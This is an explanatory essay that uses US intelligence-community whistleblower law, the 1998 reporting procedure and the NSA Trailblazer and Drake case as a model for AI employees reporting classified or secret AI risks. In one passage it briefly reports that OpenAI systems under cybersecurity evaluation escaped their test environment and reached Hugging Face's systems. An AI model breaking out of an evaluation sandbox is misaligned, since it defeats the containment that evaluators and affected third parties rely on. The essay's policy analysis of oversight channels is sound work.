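# National-security whistleblowing channels as a model for disclosing sensitive AI information

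## What a cleared reporting channel is and why AI employees might need one

A cleared reporting channel lets someone who knows a government secret report wrongdoing to a person authorised to hear it. The United States has several for the staff and contractors of its intelligence community, a group of 18 agencies and offices. A CIA officer who discovers an illegal programme can lawfully take its classified details to an investigator inside the agency, and from there to two committees of Congress, but not to a newspaper. On paper, the law also forbids her superiors to punish her for using the channel.

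For a long time, employees of AI companies had little reason to think about cleared reporting channels, because their secrets were commercial. In 2026, the US government briefly put export controls on two Anthropic models and ordered a partly classified process for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. An engineer at an AI company may therefore learn about a danger that both her employer and her government forbid her to describe in public.

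### Classified information and who may see it

Classified information is information that the US government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed without authorisation. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules. They were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the classification system.

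Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be owned, controlled, or produced by the government, or produced for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The classification level depends on the expected damage, with "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage, and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

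To see classified information, a person must also have a security clearance, which is the government's finding that she is eligible to receive such material. She must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information, usually because her job requires it. Two people with Top Secret clearances in neighbouring offices may therefore have no right to read each other's files. Similarly, a would-be whistleblower's colleague or lawyer may have a clearance but still not be authorised to hear what she wants to report.

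The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. An authorized holder of classified information who thinks it is improperly marked may challenge the marking and appeal to an interagency panel, and agencies must protect her from retribution for doing so. But the information remains classified even if she is certain that the marking hides a crime, and a pending challenge does not permit her to publish it. Someone else's leak does not permit her to publish it either, because under the order a leak does not automatically declassify information.

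### Where ordinary whistleblower law stops

The main federal law for government whistleblowers is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. It protects most civil servants who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, abuse of authority, serious mismanagement or waste, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains, an employee who suffers reprisal complains first to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal body that investigates such cases. If that office drops the matter, or 120 days pass, she can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency with power to order a remedy. She has to show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the reprisal.

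The act's central provision, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, covers "any disclosure" of such wrongdoing to anyone, including a journalist. It does not cover disclosures that a law specifically prohibits, or information that an executive order requires people to keep secret in the interest of national defence or foreign affairs.

The case of Robert MacLean shows how much those exceptions matter. MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels undercover on passenger flights. In 2003 he learned that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned to save money by cutting back on marshals' overnight trips. His supervisors ignored his safety concerns, the Associated Press reported, and he told an MSNBC reporter about the plan. Members of Congress were outraged, and the government quickly reversed the plan, calling it a mistake. The TSA fired MacLean three years later, after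 discovering he was the source.

In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in MacLean's favour. A TSA regulation did prohibit his disclosure, but the Court held that a regulation is not a "law" under the first exception, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*. The information had also reached MacLean in an unclassified text message, according to FIRE, a free-speech organisation, which was fortunate for him.

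If the message had been classified, the second exception would have applied and MacLean would have had no protection for going to the press. The act still protects reports of wrongdoing that contain classified information when they are made to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. It protects classified disclosures to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the material and the disclosure reveals no intelligence sources or methods.

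Intelligence staff do not have even that much, because Congress excluded the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and four other named bodies from the act, and let the President exclude other units that mainly do intelligence work. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for Congress, describes the separate rules that apply to intelligence staff. Those rules protect only people who follow the prescribed procedures, and they do not cover disclosing classified information to the media. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code uses the term "unauthorized public disclosure" for such a disclosure made without authorisation.

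### Inspectors general and the intelligence committees

In a cleared reporting channel, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees receive disclosures instead of the press. An inspector general is an official inside an agency who investigates waste, abuse and illegality and reports to both the agency head and Congress. The larger intelligence agencies each have their own, and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, or ICIG, covers all of them. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee intelligence work and can receive classified complaints. Under a 1998 law, intelligence whistleblowers can reach Congress only through these committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Whistleblowers*.

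The case for this arrangement rests on DeVine's claim that employees who trust the official route are more likely to use it, while those who distrust it may stay silent or take classified material elsewhere. That seems plausible, but the whole system then depends on a handful of recipients. If an inspector general ignores a civil servant with unclassified evidence, she can try a journalist, but an intelligence officer with classified evidence has no lawful equivalent.

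### Three kinds of secrecy in an AI company

A trade secret is valuable business information that an employee has a duty to her employer to keep confidential. The employer can waive that duty. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) discusses the obvious AI examples, which are model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the algorithmic secrets behind a model's training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to develop it.

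Export-controlled information is technical information that nobody may send abroad, or show to certain foreign nationals, without a licence. The AI example is the two Anthropic models that the government restricted in 2026. The rules depend on the recipient's nationality and location, so an employee could break them by showing a document to a foreign colleague in the same office, even with her employer's consent.

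Information is classified when the government marks it as such, and AI companies are getting closer to handling it. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for collaboration with the private sector on security and tells several departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing advanced cyber capabilities. A company employee who learns a classified result from that process may discuss it only with people who have the clearance and the need to know.

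The same danger can involve company secrets, export-controlled information and classified information. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model can break into the software that runs power stations. That finding is a company secret, and sharing the technical details abroad might also require an export licence. The government can classify the finding only if it owns, controls or has produced the information, however alarming the finding is. If a government laboratory repeats the test and classifies its result, an employee who knows both results has to keep track of which one she is describing.

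When a government contractor without classification authority produces information she believes should be classified, the 2009 executive order requires her to protect it as if it were classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. During that time, she may not know which rules will govern a complaint involving it.

### The present position of an AI employee

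Most people who build frontier models work for private companies, and the 1989 act does not cover them. As of 20 August 2026, no single federal whistleblower law did, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Federal law generally protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegality, though the paper lists New York as an exception. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects some safety disclosures, but by the paper's account the risk must reach a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect reports of lesser dangers, but it was still pending.

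The emphasis on illegality matters because a company can do something dangerous without clearly breaking a law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a developer whose safety tests show that users could get a new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, and publicly misrepresents the test results. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but until then it is unclear whether the company has broken the law. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an employee who is fired after confidentially reporting the results to a government agency.

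*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a more ordinary example: a company may violate no existing law when it releases a model without following its own safety policy. Both works predate SB 53, which narrowed the gap in California but did not close it. In July 2026 OpenAI systems under cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an employee had seen that risk beforehand and warned a government body, her protection would have been unclear.

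Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their technical secrets. Bullock and Arnold, who favour legislation, accept that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee pass those secrets to a competitor. Limiting protection to reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials addresses much of that concern. It also makes the design similar to the intelligence model, so it would likewise depend on whoever receives the report.

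### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI employees had already proposed their own version of a reporting channel. In June 2024, weeks after news broke of OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of whom withheld their names, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault, and that laws focused on illegal activity did not cover risks that were not yet regulated.

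They asked AI companies, rather than legislators, for four commitments:

- to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to retaliate by withholding financial benefits that employees have already earned;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, provided that employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property;
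- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last request, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

That bargain suits commercial secrets, because a company can promise not to punish someone for revealing its own confidential information, but it cannot promise this for the government's. An AI employee with classified test results could not lawfully publish them even if an internal process failed, and an independent organisation could receive them only through cleared staff with a need to know. She would therefore need a channel that works without public disclosure as a last resort.

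### Four questions for comparing channels

The intelligence community has tried to run channels of that kind since 1998, with mixed results. Four questions help to compare its experience with what AI employees might need:

1. Who may receive a report? A recipient needs authority to hear the secret, and enough independence and expertise to act on it.
2. Who can delay or stop it? A report that must pass through the agency or company it accuses may never reach anyone else.
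3. What subjects qualify? A channel limited to illegality would miss many of the dangers that worry AI employees, while one open to every policy disagreement could swamp its recipients.
4. What remedy follows reprisal? An employee who loses her job or her clearance needs someone with the power to restore it, or to compensate her.

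## The 1998 act: how a classified complaint reaches Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act became law on 20 October 1998. It gives intelligence employees and contractors a way to send a classified complaint to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The complaint goes first to an inspector general and then to the head of the agency, who must forward it to the committees. Despite its name, the act did little beyond setting out this procedure, and specific protection from reprisal came only in 2012 and 2014.

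### Why Congress wrote a procedure

Before 1998, an intelligence officer who wanted to tell Congress about classified wrongdoing could ask her managers for permission or go to the committees without it. Few officers did either, according to the House Intelligence Committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998). The committee questioned junior and mid-level officers, consulted the agencies' psychologists, and learned that employees feared reprisal and disliked "breaking ranks" by going outside their agency. They wanted a recognised channel inside the agency that would protect their careers and the classified information.

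The Senate and the executive branch also disagreed about what the Constitution allowed. The committee said that until 1996 managers might discourage employees from approaching it directly, but it knew of nobody they had punished for doing so. In November of that year the Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to hand classified information to its members without authorisation. It reasoned that the President commands the armed forces and heads the executive branch, so he must have the final say over who sees national security information. The Senate rejected this view and in March 1998 voted 93 to 1 for a bill based on the opposite one, which the administration threatened to veto.

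Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee, offered a compromise in which complaints would travel through inspectors general and agency heads. In 1978, Congress had chosen a similar route for serious problems that inspectors general reported themselves. Goss's first draft acknowledged that an agency head could block a disclosure in exceptional cases. Government lawyers supported this "holdback" power with good examples. If the FBI was investigating a CIA employee for espionage, a careless disclosure in Congress could alert the suspect. A leak could also have ruined Henry Kissinger's secret negotiations with China.

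The committee found the examples compelling, but Goss removed agency heads' power to withhold complaints because he thought that acknowledging it in law could weaken Congress's own claim to the information. The committee expected agency heads to bring such concerns to it in person. It did not settle the constitutional question. The 1978 law it used as a model had left presidents free to assert, case by case, executive privilege, a claimed right to withhold some information from Congress. The 1998 act therefore gives agency heads no power to withhold a complaint, but a president can still claim one.

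The 1998 act provided no remedy for reprisal, although the bill's findings acknowledge that fear of it may have kept information from the committees. The act made reprisal a subject that employees could report to Congress, but it gave no one the power to restore a complainant's job. The House Intelligence Committee expected the new route to "reduce, if not eliminate" fear of reprisal, since employees would be dealing with an inspector general in their own agency, and existing law already prohibited reprisals for complaining to one. The committee was relying on agencies to obey that prohibition and on its own angry response if they did not.

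### What counts as an urgent concern

The procedure is open only to an employee who has an "urgent concern". Under the version that governs the ICIG, in the U.S. Congress's *National Security Act of 1947* (1947) as amended, the term covers three kinds of complaint:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy;
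- a false statement to Congress, or a wilful withholding of information from Congress, on a material fact about an intelligence activity;
- a reprisal, or threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

The words "problem" and "deficiency" extend the definition well beyond illegality. If an agency uses software to find missile launchers in satellite images, and an engineer discovers that it often misses them, she could plausibly report a serious deficiency, even though the agency may have broken no law by continuing to rely on it. A colleague who thinks the agency should spend less on satellites and more on human spies has a policy disagreement, which does not qualify. The case is harder for an employee who thinks a lawful programme is reckless. She would probably need to point to something going wrong in how it operates, because an objection to its existence looks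 like a policy disagreement.

The requirement that a complaint concern an intelligence activity restricts AI employees more tightly. If the engineer works for an AI developer with an intelligence contract, she could use this procedure to report the flaw in the software that the agency uses, but not the same flaw in a version that her company sells to farmers.

Congress widened the definition in its intelligence act for fiscal year 2023, which became law in December 2022. Previously, a problem or abuse had to involve classified information, and a complaint to the ICIG had to concern something within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence community. DeVine explains that Congress removed both limits, so an employee can now report an unclassified failure that matters to national security, and the ICIG can accept a complaint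 about an intelligence activity outside the DNI's control.

Section 416 of Title 5, the general statute for inspectors general, still contains the old phrase about classified information. Four days after widening the definition, Congress re-enacted that part of the U.S. Code using a text from October 2021, so the change now appears only in an editorial note below the section. DeVine nevertheless treats the definitions for all the inspectors general as substantively the same.

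Within the executive branch, only the inspector general can decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. Congress added this rule in 2022 after a dispute over a 2019 complaint.

### Who receives the complaint

Which inspector general employees can go to depends on where they work. CIA staff can go to the CIA's inspector general, and FBI staff can go to the Justice Department's. Staff of the NSA and three other Defense Department intelligence agencies can go to the Defense Department's inspector general. They can also start with their own agency's inspector general, who has seven days to pass the complaint to the department's. Contractors' employees can use the same routes.

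Staff and contractors across the intelligence community can instead take a complaint to the ICIG, an office Congress created in 2010. This gives employees who distrust their agency's inspector general an alternative. The President appoints the ICIG with the Senate's consent. Only the President can remove the ICIG, and must give the intelligence committees detailed written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. But the office is part of the DNI's organisation, and under the U.S. Code the ICIG reports directly to the DNI and works under the DNI's "general supervision".

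Since December 2024, a person who discloses classified information to an intelligence inspector general has made an authorised disclosure even if she lacked the clearance to see it, provided that she follows the security rules. She does not breach her nondisclosure agreement or the secrecy laws, although she still may not take classified documents home. The provision applies to any "individual", so its wording would cover an engineer at an AI company with no intelligence contract who came across a classified test result. She could tell the inspector general, but she could not use the procedure for sending an urgent concern on to Congress.

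### The steps and their deadlines

Congress last changed the procedure in December 2024, nine months after DeVine's history appeared. The U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) seems to have left it alone. Three online copies of the relevant statutes that postdate the act still reflect the 2024 changes: Counsel Stack's *Inspector General for Agency* for the CIA, PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* for the ICIG, and PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* for the rest. The procedure now works as follows:

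1. The employee submits her complaint in writing. If she cannot, the inspector general must make a written record of what she says.
2. She confirms to the inspector general that she intends to report the matter to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. The inspector general sends the complaint and the finding to the agency head. For a complaint made to the ICIG, the DNI takes the agency head's place.
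4. The agency head has seven calendar days to forward everything to the intelligence committees, and may add comments.

The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. Former employees can also use the procedure if their complaint relates to their time in the job.

Before December 2024, the 14 days began when the inspector general received the complaint. The new starting point lets an employee talk to an inspector general before she commits to involving Congress. But the law does not require the inspector general to ask the employee whether she wants to confirm, so if she assumes that her original complaint was enough, the 14 days may never begin.

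The inspector general has 14 days to decide only whether the complaint "appears credible". That is too short for a full investigation of most serious allegations, and the law does not require one. The House Intelligence Committee, whose version of the bill allowed 60 days, intended the review to be a limited check on the allegations as the employee had made them.

It is not entirely clear what happens to a complaint that the inspector general does not find credible. Under the original act, the inspector general forwarded a complaint only after finding it credible. Congress rewrote that provision in 2001, according to the amendment history on Counsel Stack, so that the inspector general must send the agency head notice of the finding "together with the complaint or information". Read literally, the agency head receives every complaint and must forward even those not found credible to Congress.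 Yet DeVine, writing long after the change, describes inspectors general as forwarding only credible complaints, so an employee would be unwise to count on the literal reading.

An agency head may also be the subject of the complaint. Since 2014, an agency head who decides that a complaint creates a conflict of interest must return it to the inspector general. The weakness of this rule is that it relies on agency heads to identify their own conflicts. Under section 416, the inspector general then sends the returned complaint to the DNI and, if the agency belongs to the Defense Department, to the Secretary of Defense. Each recipient must forward it to Congress within seven days.

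The ICIG's statute lacks even this bypass. If an employee accuses the DNI in a complaint to the ICIG, the ICIG must send the complaint to the DNI, who is then responsible for forwarding it to Congress.

### Going to the committees directly

An employee may contact either or both committees herself if the inspector general does not find her complaint credible or does not send it to the agency head accurately. The House committee wanted the employee alone to judge whether the inspector general had forwarded it accurately. An inspector general who forwards a weakened version and declares the matter closed therefore cannot stop her from contacting the committees.

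Before contacting the committees, she must give the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she intends to contact them. She must then get guidance from the agency head, again through the inspector general, on how to contact the committees in line with "appropriate security practices", and she must follow it.

Requiring guidance makes sense because intelligence staff sometimes work on programmes that most members of the intelligence committees may not know about. At the 1998 hearings, the CIA's general counsel gave the example of a covert action that the President had disclosed only to certain congressional leaders. A complainant who described it to whichever committee staffer answered the telephone could expose the operation while trying to report a problem with it. She may not know which staff have the right clearances, but the agency can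 tell her.

But the law sets no deadline for the guidance, so an agency head who has no right to stop a complaint can still delay it by failing to explain how to deliver it. This restores some of the power to hold back complaints that Goss removed from the bill, without requiring the agency head to justify using it. In 2025, a complaint about the DNI was delayed over this guidance.

A second gap in the direct route appears when the ICIG finds a complaint credible and sends an accurate copy to the DNI, but the DNI refuses to forward it. Because the ICIG has acted correctly, neither of the two conditions for using the direct route is met. The House committee seems not to have intended this, since its report describes the direct route as available whenever a complaint does not reach Congress. The text of the law is narrower, and the problem arose in practice in 2019.

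The House Intelligence Committee said that the employee could give notice and obtain guidance anonymously through the inspector general. The ICIG may not reveal a complainant's identity without her consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable during an investigation or the Justice Department needs her identity to decide whether to prosecute.

### One complaint, two routes

The engineer with the faulty image software illustrates both routes. Suppose she works for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, and learns that officials told Congress the software had passed tests it had failed. That would be a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity. She takes her complaint to the ICIG on 1 March 2027 and confirms two days later that she wants it to go to Congress. Suppose also that everyone else takes the full time the law allows.

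| Date in 2027 | If the ICIG finds the complaint credible | If the ICIG does not find it credible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The engineer submits a written complaint. | The engineer submits a written complaint. |
| 3 March | She confirms that she intends to report to Congress. Day 1 of 14. | She confirms that she intends to report to Congress. Day 1 of 14. |
| 16 March | The ICIG sends the complaint and finding to the DNI. | The ICIG sends the complaint and the adverse finding to the DNI. |
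| 19 March | The ICIG tells her about the finding. | The ICIG tells her about the finding. |
| 22 March | The DNI still has the complaint. | She gives the ICIG her statement and notice for the DNI, and asks for security guidance. |
| 23 March | The DNI forwards the complaint to both committees. | She waits. The DNI has no deadline for replying. |
| 26 March | The ICIG tells her that the committees have it. | She waits. |
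| 13 April | | The DNI's guidance arrives through the ICIG. |
| 14 April | | She contacts the committees in the way the guidance directs. |

The 14 days include the day she confirms, so they end on 16 March. If the finding is favourable, the committees receive the complaint 20 days after she confirms. If it is unfavourable, she reaches them after 42 days in this example, but that figure depends on my assumption that the DNI takes about three weeks to reply. The law would also allow three months. On the literal reading of the 2001 amendment, the DNI should also have forwarded the complaint and the adverse finding by 23 March. The committees would then already have had her allegations, with a note that the ICIG did not find them credible.

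### Halting an investigation

The DNI has more power over the investigation of a complaint than over its forwarding. When Congress created the ICIG in 2010, it allowed the DNI to prohibit the ICIG from starting, continuing or finishing any investigation, inspection, audit or review if the DNI decides that this is necessary "to protect vital national security interests of the United States".

Within seven days of such a decision, the DNI must send the intelligence committees a statement of reasons and tell the ICIG about it. The ICIG should also get a copy, unless this would endanger intelligence sources and methods. The ICIG may then send the committees comments. This is a better safeguard than the rules on security guidance provide, because the DNI must explain the decision by a fixed date.

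The provision that lets the DNI halt the ICIG's work does not mention urgent concerns, which have their own procedure and deadlines elsewhere in the statute. The natural reading is that a DNI could halt the ICIG's investigation of the image software but would still have to forward the engineer's complaint, so the committees would have her allegation without an independent investigation of it. A DNI might argue that the ICIG's 14-day credibility check is a "review" that the DNI can prohibit, and the statute does not define "review" in a way that clearly rules this out.

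### No appeal to a court

If the engineer thinks the ICIG wrongly dismissed her complaint, she cannot ask a judge to reconsider it. The 1998 act still bars courts from reviewing what inspectors general and agency heads do under the procedure, including the credibility finding, the forwarding of the complaint and the security guidance. The deadlines are legal duties, but a complainant has no obvious way to enforce them.

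That leaves Congress to enforce them, which it can do only if it knows a complaint exists. A complainant may tell any member or staffer of the intelligence committees that she has made a complaint and when she made it, without first obtaining security guidance. She may not use this provision to describe the complaint's classified contents. A committee that hears from her can ask the agency where the complaint is. It will also need to ask when she confirmed her intention to report to Congress, since the 14 days now run from then.

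If the ICIG and the DNI cannot resolve a difference that affects the ICIG's duties, Congress requires the ICIG to report it to the intelligence committees immediately. The ICIG does not need the DNI's agreement to do this, so reporting offers a way around a DNI who holds up a complaint, but only if the ICIG is willing to dispute the DNI before Congress.

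## The NSA Trailblazer complaint, 2002 to 2011

The 1998 act relied on agencies not to retaliate against complainants. In 2002, three retired NSA employees and a House Intelligence Committee staffer complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, an NSA surveillance programme. Auditors spent more than a year on the complaint and supported much of it. The FBI later investigated the complainants as suspected leakers, and prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, an NSA executive who had helped the auditors, with ten felonies.

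### ThinThread and Trailblazer

In the 1990s, digital communications were growing faster than the NSA could sort them. William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis built ThinThread to address this, and had a working prototype by 1999. It searched metadata, such as who had contacted whom, for promising leads and discarded the rest. Its designers wanted it to set apart and encrypt any traffic between foreign suspects and Americans. Diane Roark, the committee staffer, helped steer about $3 million to the project. The Cato Institute, a think tank that takes the complainants' side and later sued for the records, gives a detailed account of the project.

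The NSA's new director, Michael Hayden, preferred Trailblazer, which relied on contractors. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER And THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), the programme began in fiscal year 2000, consisted largely of commercial technology, and was not due to start operating until fiscal year 2009. Hayden stopped ThinThread's development three weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

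Hayden later defended the decision in a memoir that the Cato Institute quotes at length. His best technical advisers told him that parts of ThinThread were elegant but that it "just wouldn't scale". In a trial at a listening station in Washington State, it took months to train on a single target and produced too many false alarms. Hayden also objected to technicians lobbying a congressional staffer to reverse decisions that had gone against them inside the agency. If he was right, this was a disagreement about procurement, close to the policy disputes that the 1998 act excludes.

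### The complaint

Binney, Wiebe and Loomis retired at the end of October 2001. By Loomis's account, within days of the September 11 attacks, managers had ordered staff to build parts of ThinThread into a new warrantless surveillance programme, without the software that protected Americans' privacy. The three men tried without success to interest Congress's joint inquiry into the attacks. In September 2002, they and Roark complained to the Pentagon's hotline for fraud, waste and abuse. The hotline was separate from the 1998 procedure, which required that complaints be forwarded to Congress. Drake, who had taken over what remained of ThinThread, became the auditors' main source.

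The partly redacted summary in the inspector general's report lists four allegations. The first three are that the NSA wasted money on Trailblazer, disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs, and modified or suppressed studies. The fourth concerns ThinThread, but the released text omits most of it.

Privacy does not appear in the legible parts of that list. The national-security blog emptywheel concluded in *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer* that privacy was apparently not a significant part of the review. The auditors did ask the NSA's lawyers about the rules on Americans' communications, and the Cato Institute says the answer contradicts Hayden's claim that the lawyers considered ThinThread illegal. But the auditors limited their objective to the hotline allegations about how the NSA had acquired the two systems. They tested the claim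 that the agency was buying the wrong one, and seem to have left the complainants' fears about surveillance of Americans largely unexamined.

### What the auditors found

The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004 and issued their report on 15 December 2004, 27 months after the complaint. They concluded that the NSA was spending inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available to analysts. They also warned that the agency might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, describes both findings in *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*. The NSA's own inspector general had separately found overpayment and "inadequate management and oversight" of Trailblazer's contractors, according to The Vindicator's *Report criticizes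 project's oversight*.

An NSA team that tested ThinThread in March 2002 found no technical barrier, but warned that the system had almost no documentation and too few skilled staff to install and support it elsewhere. The warning partly supports Hayden's doubts, although missing documentation is easier to fix than a design that cannot scale.

The NSA rejected two of the auditors' six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Its director replied that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in what the agency was doing. The auditors still had some effect, because they had asked for an independent assessment of Trailblazer before its next approval decision, and in February 2005 the NSA told them it had postponed the decision, which left time for the assessment.

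The channel worked as a way of checking a secret complaint. Auditors cleared to read the evidence sided with the complainants on important points, over the objections of the agency's director. But the process was slow, and the inspector general could only recommend changes. *State sanctioned secrecy* (Eddington, 2020) puts spending on Trailblazer at at least $696 million between October 2001 and September 2005, for one failed prototype. Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst, brought the Cato Institute's lawsuit.

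### What the public could read

The report stayed secret until June 2011, when POGO obtained a heavily redacted copy. According to Eddington's *Whistleblower Retaliation* (2017), about 100 paragraphs were missing, 80 of which the government had marked unclassified. The government could withhold those 80 because a 1959 law lets the NSA keep almost any information about its activities from the public, classified or not.

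The Cato Institute's lawsuit produced a fuller copy in 2017. According to Eddington, the NSA disclosed the $696 million figure only under threat of a public trial. The judge declined to appoint a cleared expert to review 800 still-classified pages, and the parties settled in September 2020. Eddington argues that an audited agency should not be able to keep the auditors' findings from the public.

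For most of Drake's prosecution, the public could not see that auditors had backed the complaint he supported, because POGO did not publish its copy until the month the felony case against him collapsed.

### The leak investigation

POGO describes the prosecution as a suspected outgrowth of a Justice Department inquiry into who had told *The New York Times* about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. The FBI investigated all five people for leaking to *The Baltimore Sun*, according to Eddington, and searched their homes in 2007. Citing the indictment, Claburn (2010) reports in *Former NSA Official Leaked Secrets Via Hushmail* that the NSA withdrew Drake's security clearance around November 2007 and that he resigned in April 2008.

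Prosecutors built their case around Drake's contacts with a reporter who had no security clearance. A congressional staffer had introduced the two in 2005, according to The Washington Times (2010). Prosecutors alleged that Drake and the reporter then exchanged hundreds of messages through Hushmail, an encrypted email service, between February 2006 and November 2007. According to Courthouse News, they also said that he had sent the reporter classified and unclassified information, shredded documents, removed computer records and misled investigators.

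If that account is true, Drake had gone outside the cleared channel and was giving secrets to someone not authorized to receive them. Eddington agrees that Drake was the *Sun*'s source on Trailblazer's cost overruns, but says he revealed nothing classified. Even if Eddington is right, the 1989 act would not have protected Drake, because he worked for the NSA.

### The charges

The grand jury's indictment, filed on 14 April 2010, did not charge Drake with disclosing anything. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *United States of America v. Thomas Andrews Drake* (2010), the ten counts are:

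- five of wilfully retaining national defence information, under the Espionage Act;
- one of obstructing justice;
- four of making false statements.

Prosecutors had considered a broader case. Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration’s War on Leaks* reports that an undated draft indictment alleged that the 2002 complainants had coordinated with one another and with Drake to reveal secrets to *Sun* reporter Siobhan Gorman. Of the four crimes in the draft, only retention appeared in the final indictment. Legal experts told the magazine that retention is easier to prove than conspiracy or disclosure. Prosecutors never charged the other four people.

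Most of the retention charges against Drake concerned documents associated with his cooperation with the auditors, according to POGO. A witness has good reason to keep records that support her account, but permission to read a classified document at work does not include permission to store it at home. The 2024 provision has the same limit, so an AI engineer who kept a copy of a classified test result would risk prosecution even if her complaint was lawful.

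### The plea

The court filings listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *USA v. Thomas A. Drake* show that much of the case was about secrecy. In February 2011 prosecutors asked the judge to exclude evidence of whistleblowing and of overclassification, the government's habit of marking information secret without good reason. They also opposed the defence's request for the inspector general's audit documents. In April the judge refused to dismiss the charges.

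The two sides then argued over which classified material could appear at trial. On 5 June the government said it would remove all reference to a certain technology. Drake signed a plea agreement on 9 June, and the next day the government asked the court to dismiss the indictment at sentencing. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding authorised use of a computer. On 15 July 2011 the court sentenced him to one year's probation and community service.

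No jury decided whether Drake had leaked secrets or unlawfully kept them. Prosecutors dropped all ten felony counts, which is good evidence that they had overreached but does not prove that everything he did was authorised. By then he had lost his government career, and according to Eddington the legal battle had wrecked his finances. The 2012 protections came too late for him, and Edward Snowden later cited Drake's treatment as a reason for avoiding official channels.

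### John Crane's allegations

In May 2016 John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, publicly accused his old office of betraying whistleblowers. He had lost his job there in 2013 after 25 years in government (Government Executive, 2016). His duties had included protecting whistleblowers, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016).

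Crane alleged that officials had illegally given the complainants' names to FBI agents investigating a 2005 leak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Claim*. The office had promised in the 2004 audit report's hotline notice that "the identity of each writer and caller is fully protected", so if Crane is right, it broke that promise.

Crane also alleged that officials had destroyed documents from the Trailblazer audit. During the criminal case, the Justice Department told the judge that most of the paper records of Drake's cooperation had been destroyed under "a standard document destruction policy", according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon likely destroyed evidence NSA whistle-blower case*. Crane said the office's general counsel had instead told him that the destruction was inadvertent. He said he had warned the general counsel that the destruction could lead to accusations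 of obstructing a criminal investigation. The NSA denied retaliating against Drake.

In March 2016 the Office of Special Counsel found a "substantial likelihood" of wrongdoing, which was enough to justify an investigation but did not establish that anyone had broken the law. The office referred the matter to the Justice Department's inspector general, who investigated the general counsel of the Pentagon inspector general's office and a former acting inspector general, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Officials Now Under Justice Department Probe* (2016). A related part of Crane's case, about disclosures he said his bosses had buried, stalled in October 2017 when the Office of Special Counsel cited conflicting laws, according to Government Executive's *A Whistleblower’s Case Against Pentagon IG Stalls in Interagency Stalemate* (2017).

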